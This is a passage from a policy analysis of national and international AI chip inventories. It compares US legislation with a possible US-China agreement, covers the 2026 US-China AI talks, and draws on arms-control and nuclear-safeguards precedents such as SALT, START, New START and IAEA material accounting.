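| European regulation | Location, power and energy use | Location, power and energy use | Nothing |
| MIRI's register | 40,000 chips, with serial numbers | 25,000 chips, with serial numbers | 24 chips, with serial numbers |

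The Chip Security Act would cover about two-thirds of Arvenia's compute, far more than the American rule for domestic clusters. The US government could therefore end up with a better record of chips abroad than of chips at home. No American law would then require a full count of domestic chips, although most of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

Each of these governments can compel companies to answer. Export officials can withhold a licence, and national authorities enforce EU law on European operators. None of the rules gives a foreign rival access to the results, so officials in Washington or Brussels can ask for details that the same companies would fight to keep out of an international register.

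The three American attempts before the Chip Security Act all failed. The cluster reporting order lasted less than 15 months, the diffusion rule four months, and the tiered draft eight days after it became public. The executive branch could abandon each one without a vote in Congress. The European regulation has done better, with two rounds of reports by mid-2025, but those reports cover electricity and leave out military sites.

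A later president could not revoke the Chip Security Act by executive order, because only Congress can repeal a statute. But the committee's text requires reliable checks only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate". A reluctant Commerce Department could comply by accepting signed statements from exporters, and could decide not to keep the record of locations.

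## Why an international agreement is harder to pass than a national rule

The American draft rule of 2024 would have made companies report any cluster of roughly 100,000 H100s or more to the Commerce Department every quarter. Suppose that Congress revived this duty as a law, and that the United States and China also negotiated an agreement to send each other the same reports. The companies would answer the same questions either way, but almost every step of adoption would differ:

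| | US law | US-China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any member of Congress | Only the two governments, and both must want to talk |
| Who can block it | Leaders of either house, 41 senators, the president | Either government, and 34 senators if it is a treaty |
| Majority needed | Half of each house, and usually 60 senators | Two-thirds of the senators present for a treaty, plus China's approval |
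| Changing the text to win votes | Congress can amend it freely | Any change needs the other government's consent |
| Who enforces it | The Commerce Department and the courts | Each government, by holding back its own reports |
| How it ends | Congress passes another law | Either government withdraws |

### One duty, two routes

A single senator could introduce the law. It would need a simple majority in both houses and the president's signature, but Senate rules let 41 members prolong debate indefinitely, so most bills need 60 votes there. Supporters can avoid a separate vote by attaching the measure to a bill that Congress has to pass, as they did with the Chip Security Act. Once the law was in force, a company that hid a cluster would risk fines. China would have no say in the law's passage or enforcement.

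Only the US president can negotiate with China, and China must be willing. The two governments would have to agree on whose clusters count, how to treat chips rented abroad and how to check the reports. Each would then need approval at home. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders actually decide.

Even with an agreement, each government would still need some legal power to make its own companies report. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress took another 18 months to pass the act that made American companies comply. Two countries that agreed to exchange cluster reports would each need a national rule before the exchange could begin.

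### Two-level games

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). He treats a negotiation as two games played at once. The negotiators bargain with each other, and each also bargains with the groups at home whose approval the deal needs, such as legislators, ministries, the armed forces and industry. Putnam calls the set of deals that would win this approval a country's win-set. The United States and China, for example, can reach an agreement only if their win-sets have at least one deal in common.

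Those who must ratify a treaty at home vote on a finished text. If senators amend it, the negotiators have to go back to the other government, which may lose some of its own supporters over the change. Congress can bargain over a bill clause by clause until enough members support it, but a treaty leaves much less room for this.

The choice of procedure changes the size of the win-set. Suppose that the two countries are considering three versions of a declaration and that the people who must approve them feel as follows (the answers are invented):

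| What the two countries would exchange | US president alone | 67 senators | China's leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| National totals | Yes | No, too easy to fake | Yes |
| Addresses and chip counts of large sites | Yes | No, too easy to fake | No |
| Full register, with inspections | Yes | Yes | No |

If the president can act alone, the United States and China can exchange national totals of AI compute. If he needs the Senate's approval, no version of the agreement passes, although each has some support. Making the checks stronger gains votes in the Senate but reduces support in Beijing.

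Putnam also points out that a small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that his legislature will accept nothing less. But if both sides have small win-sets, there may be no deal that both can accept. A government may also sign in good faith and then fail to get the deal approved, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. The Senate's rules make this unusually likely in the United States, so Chinese officials have good reason to worry about it when they negotiate with the US.

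Win-sets also shrink when people are comfortable without a deal, as senators could be while export licences and satellites supply much of the information. Fear of China narrows the American win-set further. Qian describes a habit of thinking that China is always about to catch up, even though its models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development.

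### What the Senate has approved and rejected

The US Constitution lets the president make a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. Three arms control votes show how differently this can turn out:

| Treaty | Signed | Senate vote | For | Against | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | 74 | 26 | 67 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | October 1999 | 48 | 51 | 67 |
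| New START, on US and Russian nuclear forces | April 2010 | December 2010 | 71 | 26 | 65 |

Both successes involved concessions. The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention. While seeking votes for New START, President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons. Bargains like these don't change the treaty's text, so the other governments don't have to agree to them.

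The two-thirds rule didn't decide any of these three votes. Both approved treaties got more than the 60 votes that an ordinary bill usually needs, and the test ban got less than half the Senate. The rule did decide the 2012 vote on the UN convention on the rights of disabled people, which fell five votes short of two-thirds, at 61 to 38. Much of the convention followed the Americans with Disabilities Act, which the Senate had passed by 91 to 6 in 1990, and supporters said it would require no change in American law. The two votes were 22 years apart, in very different Senates, so the convention's international form can't account for the whole drop in support. But opponents mainly attacked that form, arguing that the convention threatened American sovereignty.

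In 1992 Congress attached a clause to a spending bill that halted American nuclear tests for nine months and was to ban them after September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush opposed the restriction but signed the bill. The United States has observed a moratorium since then, yet in 1999 the Senate refused to make the same restraint a treaty obligation. Critics of the treaty doubted that anyone could detect small foreign tests. They also worried that the United States would be unable to resume testing if its warheads became unreliable. Congress could have changed the 1992 law without consulting other countries.

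Presidents usually avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. More than nine in ten US international agreements since the Second World War are executive agreements, which the president concludes alone or with a simple majority in both houses. A separate arms control law forbids the president to limit American forces in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. That law would probably not apply to an agreement to declare compute, because a declaration doesn't limit forces.

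It is less clear how much the president could declare on his own. The government could estimate a national total from public sources or ask companies for it, as the Commerce Department did in its January 2024 survey. But a site-by-site register would consist largely of information that companies regard as trade secrets, and it is a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The president would probably need Congress to authorize declaring the full register.

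### Enforcement with no higher authority

A court can punish an American company that ignores the reporting law, but no court could punish China or the United States for breaking a treaty. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction, and neither country accepts it in general. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but either country could veto them.

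Each government could therefore respond to a false report mainly by ending its own. This is reciprocity, and it works only if the threat is large enough. In a simple form, a state keeps an agreement as long as

G × t ≤ L

where G is what it would gain each quarter by cheating, t is the number of quarters before the other side finds out and responds, and L is what it loses when that happens. Suppose that an exchange of chip counts has G = 1, t = 3 and L = 5. Cheating gains 3 and costs 5, so both sides stay honest. A cap on training large models might have G = 10 and L = 20, because the secret project is worth more and so is the other side's restraint. Cheating then gains 30 and costs 20. Better inspections could reduce t to 1 and rescue the cap, but inspections are what governments most want to refuse.

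George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states obey most of their treaties most of the time, and had concluded that punishment matters little. Downs and his colleagues call an agreement deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would without it. Deep agreements create stronger temptations to cheat, so they need heavier punishments, which states can seldom arrange. The argument is hard to test, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the treaty.

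By this standard, a compute inventory is shallow because a state could go on buying and using as many chips as it liked, but deep because no government would give a rival the addresses of its data centres unless an agreement required it. The punishment is also weak, since a state that stops reporting loses only the other side's reports. If Arvenia, the invented country with 59,022 H100-equivalents, stopped sending its register to Washington, American officials would hardly notice, so smaller states would have almost no way to make the United States keep its side of the agreement.

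Treaties are also easier to leave than to join. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on six months' notice, without a vote in Congress. A reporting law, like any statute, would be safer from a change of president. Chinese negotiators who gave up information in exchange for an American promise couldn't count on the next president to keep it.

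### The US-China talks of 2026

Talks between the US and China have so far produced only terms that need no vote in either country. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent told reporters it was important to move "from opaque to more transparency". But he presented the proposal as a communication channel rather than a treaty, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

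The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Beijing has wanted to discuss those controls more consistently than any other topic. Easing them would be the most obvious concession the United States could offer in return for a Chinese inventory, so excluding them makes an already difficult deal harder. The exclusion is also slightly awkward because China's commerce ministry says the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

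Five days after Bessent's proposal, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced the incident channel and the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The governments also use different names for the dialogue. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House said both had agreed on "super intelligence", while China's foreign ministry announced a "China-US AI Dialogue" and said only that it respected the American wording. An inventory would require them to agree on definitions of a chip, a cluster and a location, which matter more than the dialogue's name.

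Trump said the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him on sharing with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He was speaking about AI in general, not chip counts, but he seems unlikely to make an exception for a list of American data centres. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

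Beijing is friendlier to international governance but wary of American proposals to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing" the most advanced AI development. When Reuters asked about such calls on 14 September, China's foreign ministry said that spreading threat narratives and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the ministry was responding to the framing, not taking a position on any particular mechanism. Amodei had combined his proposal with blocking chip sales to China, and Zhao expects Beijing to judge such plans partly by how they affect competition. Beijing would be just as suspicious if the United States asked for China's chip inventory while American officials were looking for smuggled chips.

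The difference between national and international rules was visible in one week in November. On the 16th, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

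The export rule contains legal definitions and numerical thresholds, but VOA reported that the military understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. Xinhua quoted Xi as saying the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's official account mentioned no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Neither government has answered that question.

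Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a new position for him, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. During the same trip, he had promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasted the two leaders' approaches.

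At home, the administration has got promises from companies that are more specific than anything agreed in Shenzhen, because they have deadlines. On 3 December it met the firms that had joined its voluntary AI accord, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These promises can't be enforced in court.

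### The United Nations

Governments could also pursue declarations through the UN, where they would have to choose between rules that are easy to adopt and rules that bind. A General Assembly resolution needs no ratification, and no state can veto it, but it creates no legal duty to report anything. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in 2024. In August 2025 the Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI. A chip inventory would fit badly into that mandate, because the same chips can do military and civilian work.

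The Security Council can bind every state without any parliament's approval. In 2004 it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and called on them to report how they were doing it. It could in principle create a chip register the same way, but either the United States or China could veto it. The two could therefore use the council to impose declarations on other states, but only once they agreed with each other.

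China and the United States agree on more about AI than their positions on international governance suggest. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, but Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Transparency was one of the strongest areas, but in these documents it means what a user can learn about an AI system, so a government can favour it and still keep its data centres secret. The researchers left out international declarations and finished the analysis before Trump revoked the Biden order, one of their main American sources.

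### Advice to aim low

Many specialists who want the talks to succeed advise against seeking anything like an inventory now. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want government experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without negotiating or making either side's actions conditional on the other's. They reject a binding treaty, or even shared norms, as a goal. Their model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments already held that view and negotiated only when and how to announce it.

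Downs and his colleagues would call this a very shallow agreement, which is why it was possible. Exchanging compute inventories, by contrast, is a bargain, because the United States gains nothing by giving China its register unless it gets China's in return.

MacCarthy and Schonander also have a practical reason for modest aims. When the United States and China met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade, so the two sides were still some way from agreeing on a method for counting chips.

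Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also favours starting small. In an interview in May, he recommended non-binding guidelines, limited sharing of information about misuse, and a hotline (Hass and Chan, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*). At a Brookings event in October, he suggested "selective sharing" instead of negotiating detailed rules on what each side must disclose, according to *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. Before the Shenzhen meeting, he called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

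James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the same Brookings event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because the two sides lack the data for such negotiations. The problem is partly circular, since exchanging inventories would supply some of that data. If Lewis is right, the two sides might have to exchange a few figures before any serious talks about limits, although he suggests discussing standards, principles and guidelines instead.

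Chris McGuire, the defender of export controls who wrote about Huawei's chip deficit, thinks the talks should aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines for cyber operations and other dangers. MacCarthy and Schonander think both plans are too ambitious for the next phase. Neither plan, as they describe it, includes an exchange of chip counts.

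### Quick agreements and slow laws

Some international agreements are reached much faster than legislation is passed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the memorandum creating their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, without a Senate vote, and the line was working by the end of August. The incident channel of 2026 took five days from proposal to announcement, though neither government has yet shown that it works. The Chip Security Act was still waiting for a final vote 19 months after its introduction, and the three earlier American attempts to count or track chips failed even though no foreign government blocked them.

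These cases show that agreements between states are not always harder to pass than national rules. A hotline is easy to agree on because it reveals almost nothing and neither side gains by cheating on it. A reporting law can fail because it costs companies money or displeases a new president. A fair comparison is between an agreement and a national rule that require the same thing.

Climate policy is a harder test because one of its treaties, the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, requires states to report national inventories of their greenhouse gas emissions. President George H. W. Bush signed it that June, and the Senate approved it less than four months later. It set no binding limits on emissions, and most of the figures came from energy statistics that governments already published. A treaty that only requires reporting can therefore pass quickly when the information isn't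 a military secret.

The same treaty also shows that such a system depends on each government's willingness to report. The Trump administration did not submit the American inventory due in April 2025, and other governments could protest but could not force it to. In January 2026, Trump announced that the United States would leave the convention.

An exchange of national chip totals is the kind of compute declaration most like these quick agreements. Trump and Xi could probably arrange one without Senate approval, and both governments could publish their totals on the same day. But either could stop the following year, and without a list of sites, each would have little to check the other's total against.

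## Precedents in arms control: exchanging counts and coordinates of weapons

Rival states have been declaring weapons to one another for about a century. They began with lists of battleships, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to exchange the coordinates of their nuclear missile silos. States have also refused such exchanges, and the arguments behind two refusals from the early Cold War closely resemble those over a compute inventory.

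### Ship lists and yearbooks

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It named every ship each country could keep, with 18 for the United States, 22 for Britain and ten for each of the others. A country that replaced a ship had to tell the other four the new ship's dimensions and weight, and the dates when it authorised the ship and laid the keel. The treaty gave no country the right to inspect another's ships. The navies could accept these terms because, as Coe and Vaynman point out, they could already count one another's battleships, and all five countries saved money by building fewer.

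The weight of ships was harder to check than their number. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each, and Italy built several heavier ones while claiming that they met the limit. The British found out about one of them, the *Gorizia*, when it put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936. A chip register would have a similar weakness, because the type of chip at each site would be harder to check than the number of chips.

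Members of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, promised in its founding covenant to exchange "full and frank information" about their armaments. From 1924 the League's staff published an *Armaments Year-Book*, compiled largely from budgets, army laws and other documents that governments had already made public. Governments tolerated the yearbook because it contained almost nothing they wanted to hide. It gave troop numbers and military spending but little about stocks of weapons, and nobody carried out inspections to check it.

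### The census of 1949 and Open Skies

After the Second World War, France drafted a plan for a UN census of conventional arms. Every member state would have reported its troops and non-nuclear weapons to an international body, whose inspectors would have checked the reports. In October 1949 nine of the Security Council's 11 members voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. Soviet diplomats objected that the plan was meant to collect intelligence and that it left out atomic weapons. The second objection had merit. The Soviet Union had a huge army but had tested its first atomic bomb only that August, so the census would have counted the main Soviet strength and omitted the main American one.

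In July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and allow each other to photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected this "Open Skies" plan as espionage, and Eisenhower later said he had expected the rejection.

The exchange would have been lopsided, because the United States published a great deal about its forces while the Soviet Union relied on secrecy. Part of what that secrecy hid was weakness. American officials feared a large Soviet fleet of long-range bombers, but from July 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed Soviet airfields and found far fewer than expected. (A treaty of 1992 eventually allowed unarmed observation flights over North America, Europe and Russia. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021.)

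### SALT: from American estimates to Soviet numbers

The United States could already count most Soviet nuclear forces from space when the Soviet Union first supplied figures for them. Around the opening of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), Time reported that American officials estimated the Soviet force at 1,350 intercontinental missiles deployed or in preparation, compared with 1,054 American ones. Most of the information came from spy satellites. Negotiators used the term "national technical means" for satellites and other ways of gathering intelligence without the other side's cooperation.

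In the first round, SALT I, the Soviet side gave no official data, so the negotiators worked from American estimates. One Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, reportedly asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet diplomats, who were not supposed to know about them.

On 25 May 1972, the day before the two countries signed the SALT I Interim Agreement, Henry Kissinger and Soviet officials argued in Moscow over the size of the Soviet submarine fleet. The agreement would let the Soviet Union have up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers, but beyond a starting point it would have to scrap old missiles as it added new ones. The Soviet side wanted to start from 48 modern submarines. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger replied that the Americans thought the real number was 41 to 43.

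Starting at 48 submarines instead of 43 would have let the Soviet Union add five more, with 80 launchers, before it had to scrap anything. The two sides eventually settled on 740 launchers, including those on older nuclear-powered submarines. A state has a reason to exaggerate its count if the count will become the baseline for a limit. Governments might likewise exaggerate their AI chip counts if they expected a later treaty to freeze everyone at the declared level.

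For SALT II, American negotiators insisted that the Soviet Union supply its own figures. The chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semyonov, reportedly told his American counterpart, Paul Warnke, that the exchange had repealed 400 years of Russian history. Each side declared ten numbers and no locations. The main ones, from the treaty documents published by the Federation of American Scientists, were:

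| On 1 November 1978 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| **Total** | **2,284** | **2,504** |

The Soviet total could hardly have surprised American officials. A year earlier, Warnke had told senators in a closed hearing that it was about 2,500, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978). He was further off on the American total, which he put at a little under 2,100. His legal adviser corrected this to about 2,150, depending on how many B-52 bombers they counted, but the declared figure was 2,284. Even for objects as large as bombers, the definition of what to count affected the total more than secrecy did.

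This time the Soviet Union had a reason to understate its forces, because a total of 2,504 meant scrapping 254 launchers and bombers to reach the treaty's eventual ceiling of 2,250. But the United States would have noticed if the declaration had left out silos. The declaration also committed Moscow to a figure, so any later disagreement would be about specific weapons rather than whose estimate to use.

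Each side could count the other's silos by satellite but could not see how many warheads each missile carried, so negotiators adopted a type rule. If either side had ever tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. This could overstate a country's forces, but nobody had to open a missile to check. Similarly, a chip register that rates every chip at its peak speed could overstate the compute a country is using, but nobody would have to check what each chip is doing.

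The rule could not settle every case. It was unclear whether the Soviet Backfire bomber could reach the United States, so the two sides left it out of the totals. Instead, Leonid Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement about the bomber and confirmed that the Soviet Union would not produce more than 30 a year. Negotiators on AI chips would probably need similar side deals for gaming GPUs that can also run AI models.

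Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022).

### INF and START I: sites and coordinates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In an attached memorandum, they listed the coordinates of each base and support site and the missiles and launchers there, and they updated the data every six months. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, from the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a Moscow research centre, describes the INF Treaty as the first to require both full, detailed data and reliable checks on destruction.

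Inspectors visited the declared sites to confirm the initial numbers and watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to 13 years. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Mikhail Gorbachev's willingness to abandon Soviet secrecy made this exchange possible. Revealing the coordinates was also less dangerous than it might seem, because within three years no missiles would be left at the listed bases. A compute register would remain sensitive, because the data centres would stay where they were and probably hold more chips each year.

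The INF Treaty is also a precedent for declaring equipment that states keep in other countries. The United States declared its missiles, many of which were in Western Europe, and the host governments signed a separate agreement that let Soviet inspectors in. A similar arrangement could cover American-owned data centres in Malaysia, although the missiles belonged to the US government and most of the chips in those data centres belong to companies.

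The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991 to cover the long-range missiles and bombers they intended to keep. They exchanged data on each base and agreed to update it every six months. They also agreed separately to exchange geographic coordinates and site diagrams, which neither could release publicly without the other's consent. Each side's satellites had already found the other's silos, so the secrecy mainly kept the list from third parties, whereas a government declaring its AI chips would worry mainly about the rival receiving the list.

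START I also required each country to list its submarines and their home ports, but not to reveal where a submarine was at sea. An attacker who destroyed every declared silo would still have faced retaliation from the submarines. Large data centres, however, stay in one place, and a full register would list all of them.

### New START's exchanges

The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the last treaty in this series, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to replace START I. It took effect in February 2011. The two countries exchanged data twice a year on the missiles, launchers and warheads at each base. They also gave each missile and bomber a unique identifier, much as the MIRI register would record a chip's serial number. When an item moved or changed status, its owner generally had to notify the other country within days.

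The treaty allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count its warheads, which stayed covered to hide their design. The hosts didn't know in advance which missile the inspectors would pick, so they risked exposure if they lied about any missile.

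buzb.uz's *New START expires* puts the total over ten years at more than 300 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications, or about seven notifications a day. That was a lot of paperwork for two arsenals with no more than 800 launchers and bombers each. The last six-monthly exchange in which both countries took part gave these totals:

| On 1 September 2022 | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
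| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 659 | 540 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,550 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 800 | 759 |

Satellites could have supplied a good estimate of the number of launchers, but the declarations and inspections were most useful for counting warheads, because a missile with one warhead looks the same from space as a missile with three.

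### How the exchanges stopped

The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending its data. The United States then withheld its own. Both countries said they would still respect the numerical limits, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) noted.

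Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, said that US intelligence could still tell whether Russia was breaking its promises, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. But uncertainty returned first about the number of warheads, which satellites could not see. Early in 2025 the State Department reported that it could no longer confirm that Russia was within the warhead limit, and that Russia might have exceeded it slightly for part of 2024.

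New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its central limits for another year, but the United States never formally replied. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Russia then promised to stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. Representatives of the two countries also reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that reports of this plan did not mention verification and that neither president had approved it.

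Little has replaced the treaty. In February, the United States and Russia agreed to resume military dialogue and to start new arms control talks quickly (Africanews, *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, 2026). On 28 September, the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (Antiwar.com, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). He also expected them to take a long time.

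Russia suspended New START in 2023 over the war in Ukraine, ending the exchange of data on nuclear weapons after 12 years. The suspension had little to do with the exchange itself, since the two arsenals were still nearly equal, satellites could still monitor them, and the treaty's limits still applied. A crisis over Taiwan could end a US-China exchange of chip data in the same way.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI chips

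The nuclear data exchanges from SALT II onwards had several advantages. Satellites could already see most of the launchers, the two countries' forces were roughly equal, and the weapons were easy to recognise and belonged to the state. Each country also got limits on the other's weapons in return for sharing its own data. These advantages came together, so the history can't show how much each one mattered.

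Satellites would help much less with chips. The American estimate of the Soviet total was within 1% of the declared figure. By contrast, the top of Cottier and Bye's range for Horinger is about four times the bottom, and published estimates of China's national total differ by a factor of two, though intelligence agencies may do better.

The SALT negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles because satellites could see silos but not spare missiles in a warehouse. If American and Chinese negotiators followed their example, they would start by declaring large data centres. But a silo normally holds one missile, whereas a data centre can hold anywhere from a few thousand chips to hundreds of thousands.

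The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, according to Epoch AI's figures. China's nuclear diplomacy suggests how it might respond to such a gap. Beijing has refused to join arms control talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is so much smaller than theirs. Its foreign ministry called the idea "neither fair nor reasonable", according to WHEE. The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 warheads each, and Fox News reports a projection of about 1,000 for China by 2030. The gap in compute is larger than this projected nuclear gap of about four to one.

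China was objecting to talks on reducing weapons, and exchanging chip counts wouldn't stop it from catching up. But China doesn't publish the size of its nuclear arsenal, so it is reluctant to disclose its forces too. Unequal countries have sometimes agreed to declare their forces. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage in 1922, and Kissinger let the Soviet Union have more submarines partly to compensate for its geography. In both cases, though, the weaker side benefited, because the treaty also limited the stronger side. Japan still came to resent its share, and announced in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty.

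AI chips also differ from missiles in their use and ownership. An intercontinental missile has no everyday civilian use, and the government that declares it usually owns it. President Carter could tell the Soviet Union how many missiles the United States had without asking any company for permission. Most American AI compute belongs to private companies. In China, state-owned telecoms companies run some of the large data centres, but private companies such as Alibaba also own many chips.

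There are also far more items to count. Under New START, each side had at most 800 launchers and bombers, while the United States alone has something like 14 million H100-equivalents. Inspectors could check a random sample, as Baker and colleagues propose, but manufacturers' records would have to serve as the independent check on the list, as satellites did under New START.

The most important difference between the accepted and refused proposals may be whether they came with limits on weapons. In every US-Soviet nuclear exchange described here, the data helped each side check a limit on the other's weapons. The 1949 census and Open Skies offered information without limiting weapons, and the Soviet Union refused both. An agreement only to exchange chip counts would resemble those two proposals. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Stalin's government might have refused any inspections,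 and neither side had satellites in 1949 or 1955.

One partial exception is the Vienna Document of 1990, under which European states, the United States and Canada agreed to exchange yearly data on their troops and major weapons without limiting them. But two days later, many of the same governments signed a treaty limiting conventional weapons in Europe, so the exchange was part of a wider settlement.

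The United States and China are not negotiating any limit on AI chips, but Scher and colleagues would tie their register to a limit on training and build up to the full agreement in stages. The nuclear powers also moved in stages. They took 19 years to get from SALT I, when the Soviet Union supplied no data, to START I, when the two sides agreed to exchange coordinates. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may not have that long with AI, because the longer they wait, the more likely chips are to spread too widely to monitor.

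## Precedents in nuclear, chemical and biological declarations

Reactor fuel, industrial chemicals and laboratory microbes resemble AI chips more than missiles do, because they have ordinary civilian uses and companies own much of them. About 180 states report their nuclear material to the IAEA, and nearly every state reports on its chemical industry to an international body. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

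### How a state accounts for nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member without nuclear weapons to put all its peaceful nuclear material under safeguards. The safeguards agreements follow a template, the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). A state must send the agency an initial report listing this material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. The agency uses the report to create an inventory, which it keeps up to date. The state must also give the location, purpose and capacity of each nuclear facility.

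Operators then keep accounts for each "material balance area", a zone where they measure everything that enters and leaves. The state reports changes within 30 days of the end of the month, and after each stocktaking it reports the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The same calculation would work for chips. If the cloud company in Arvenia, the invented country from earlier examples, starts with 40,000 H100s, buys 3,000 and sells 1,000, it should have 42,000. If inspectors count 41,900, then 100 are missing.

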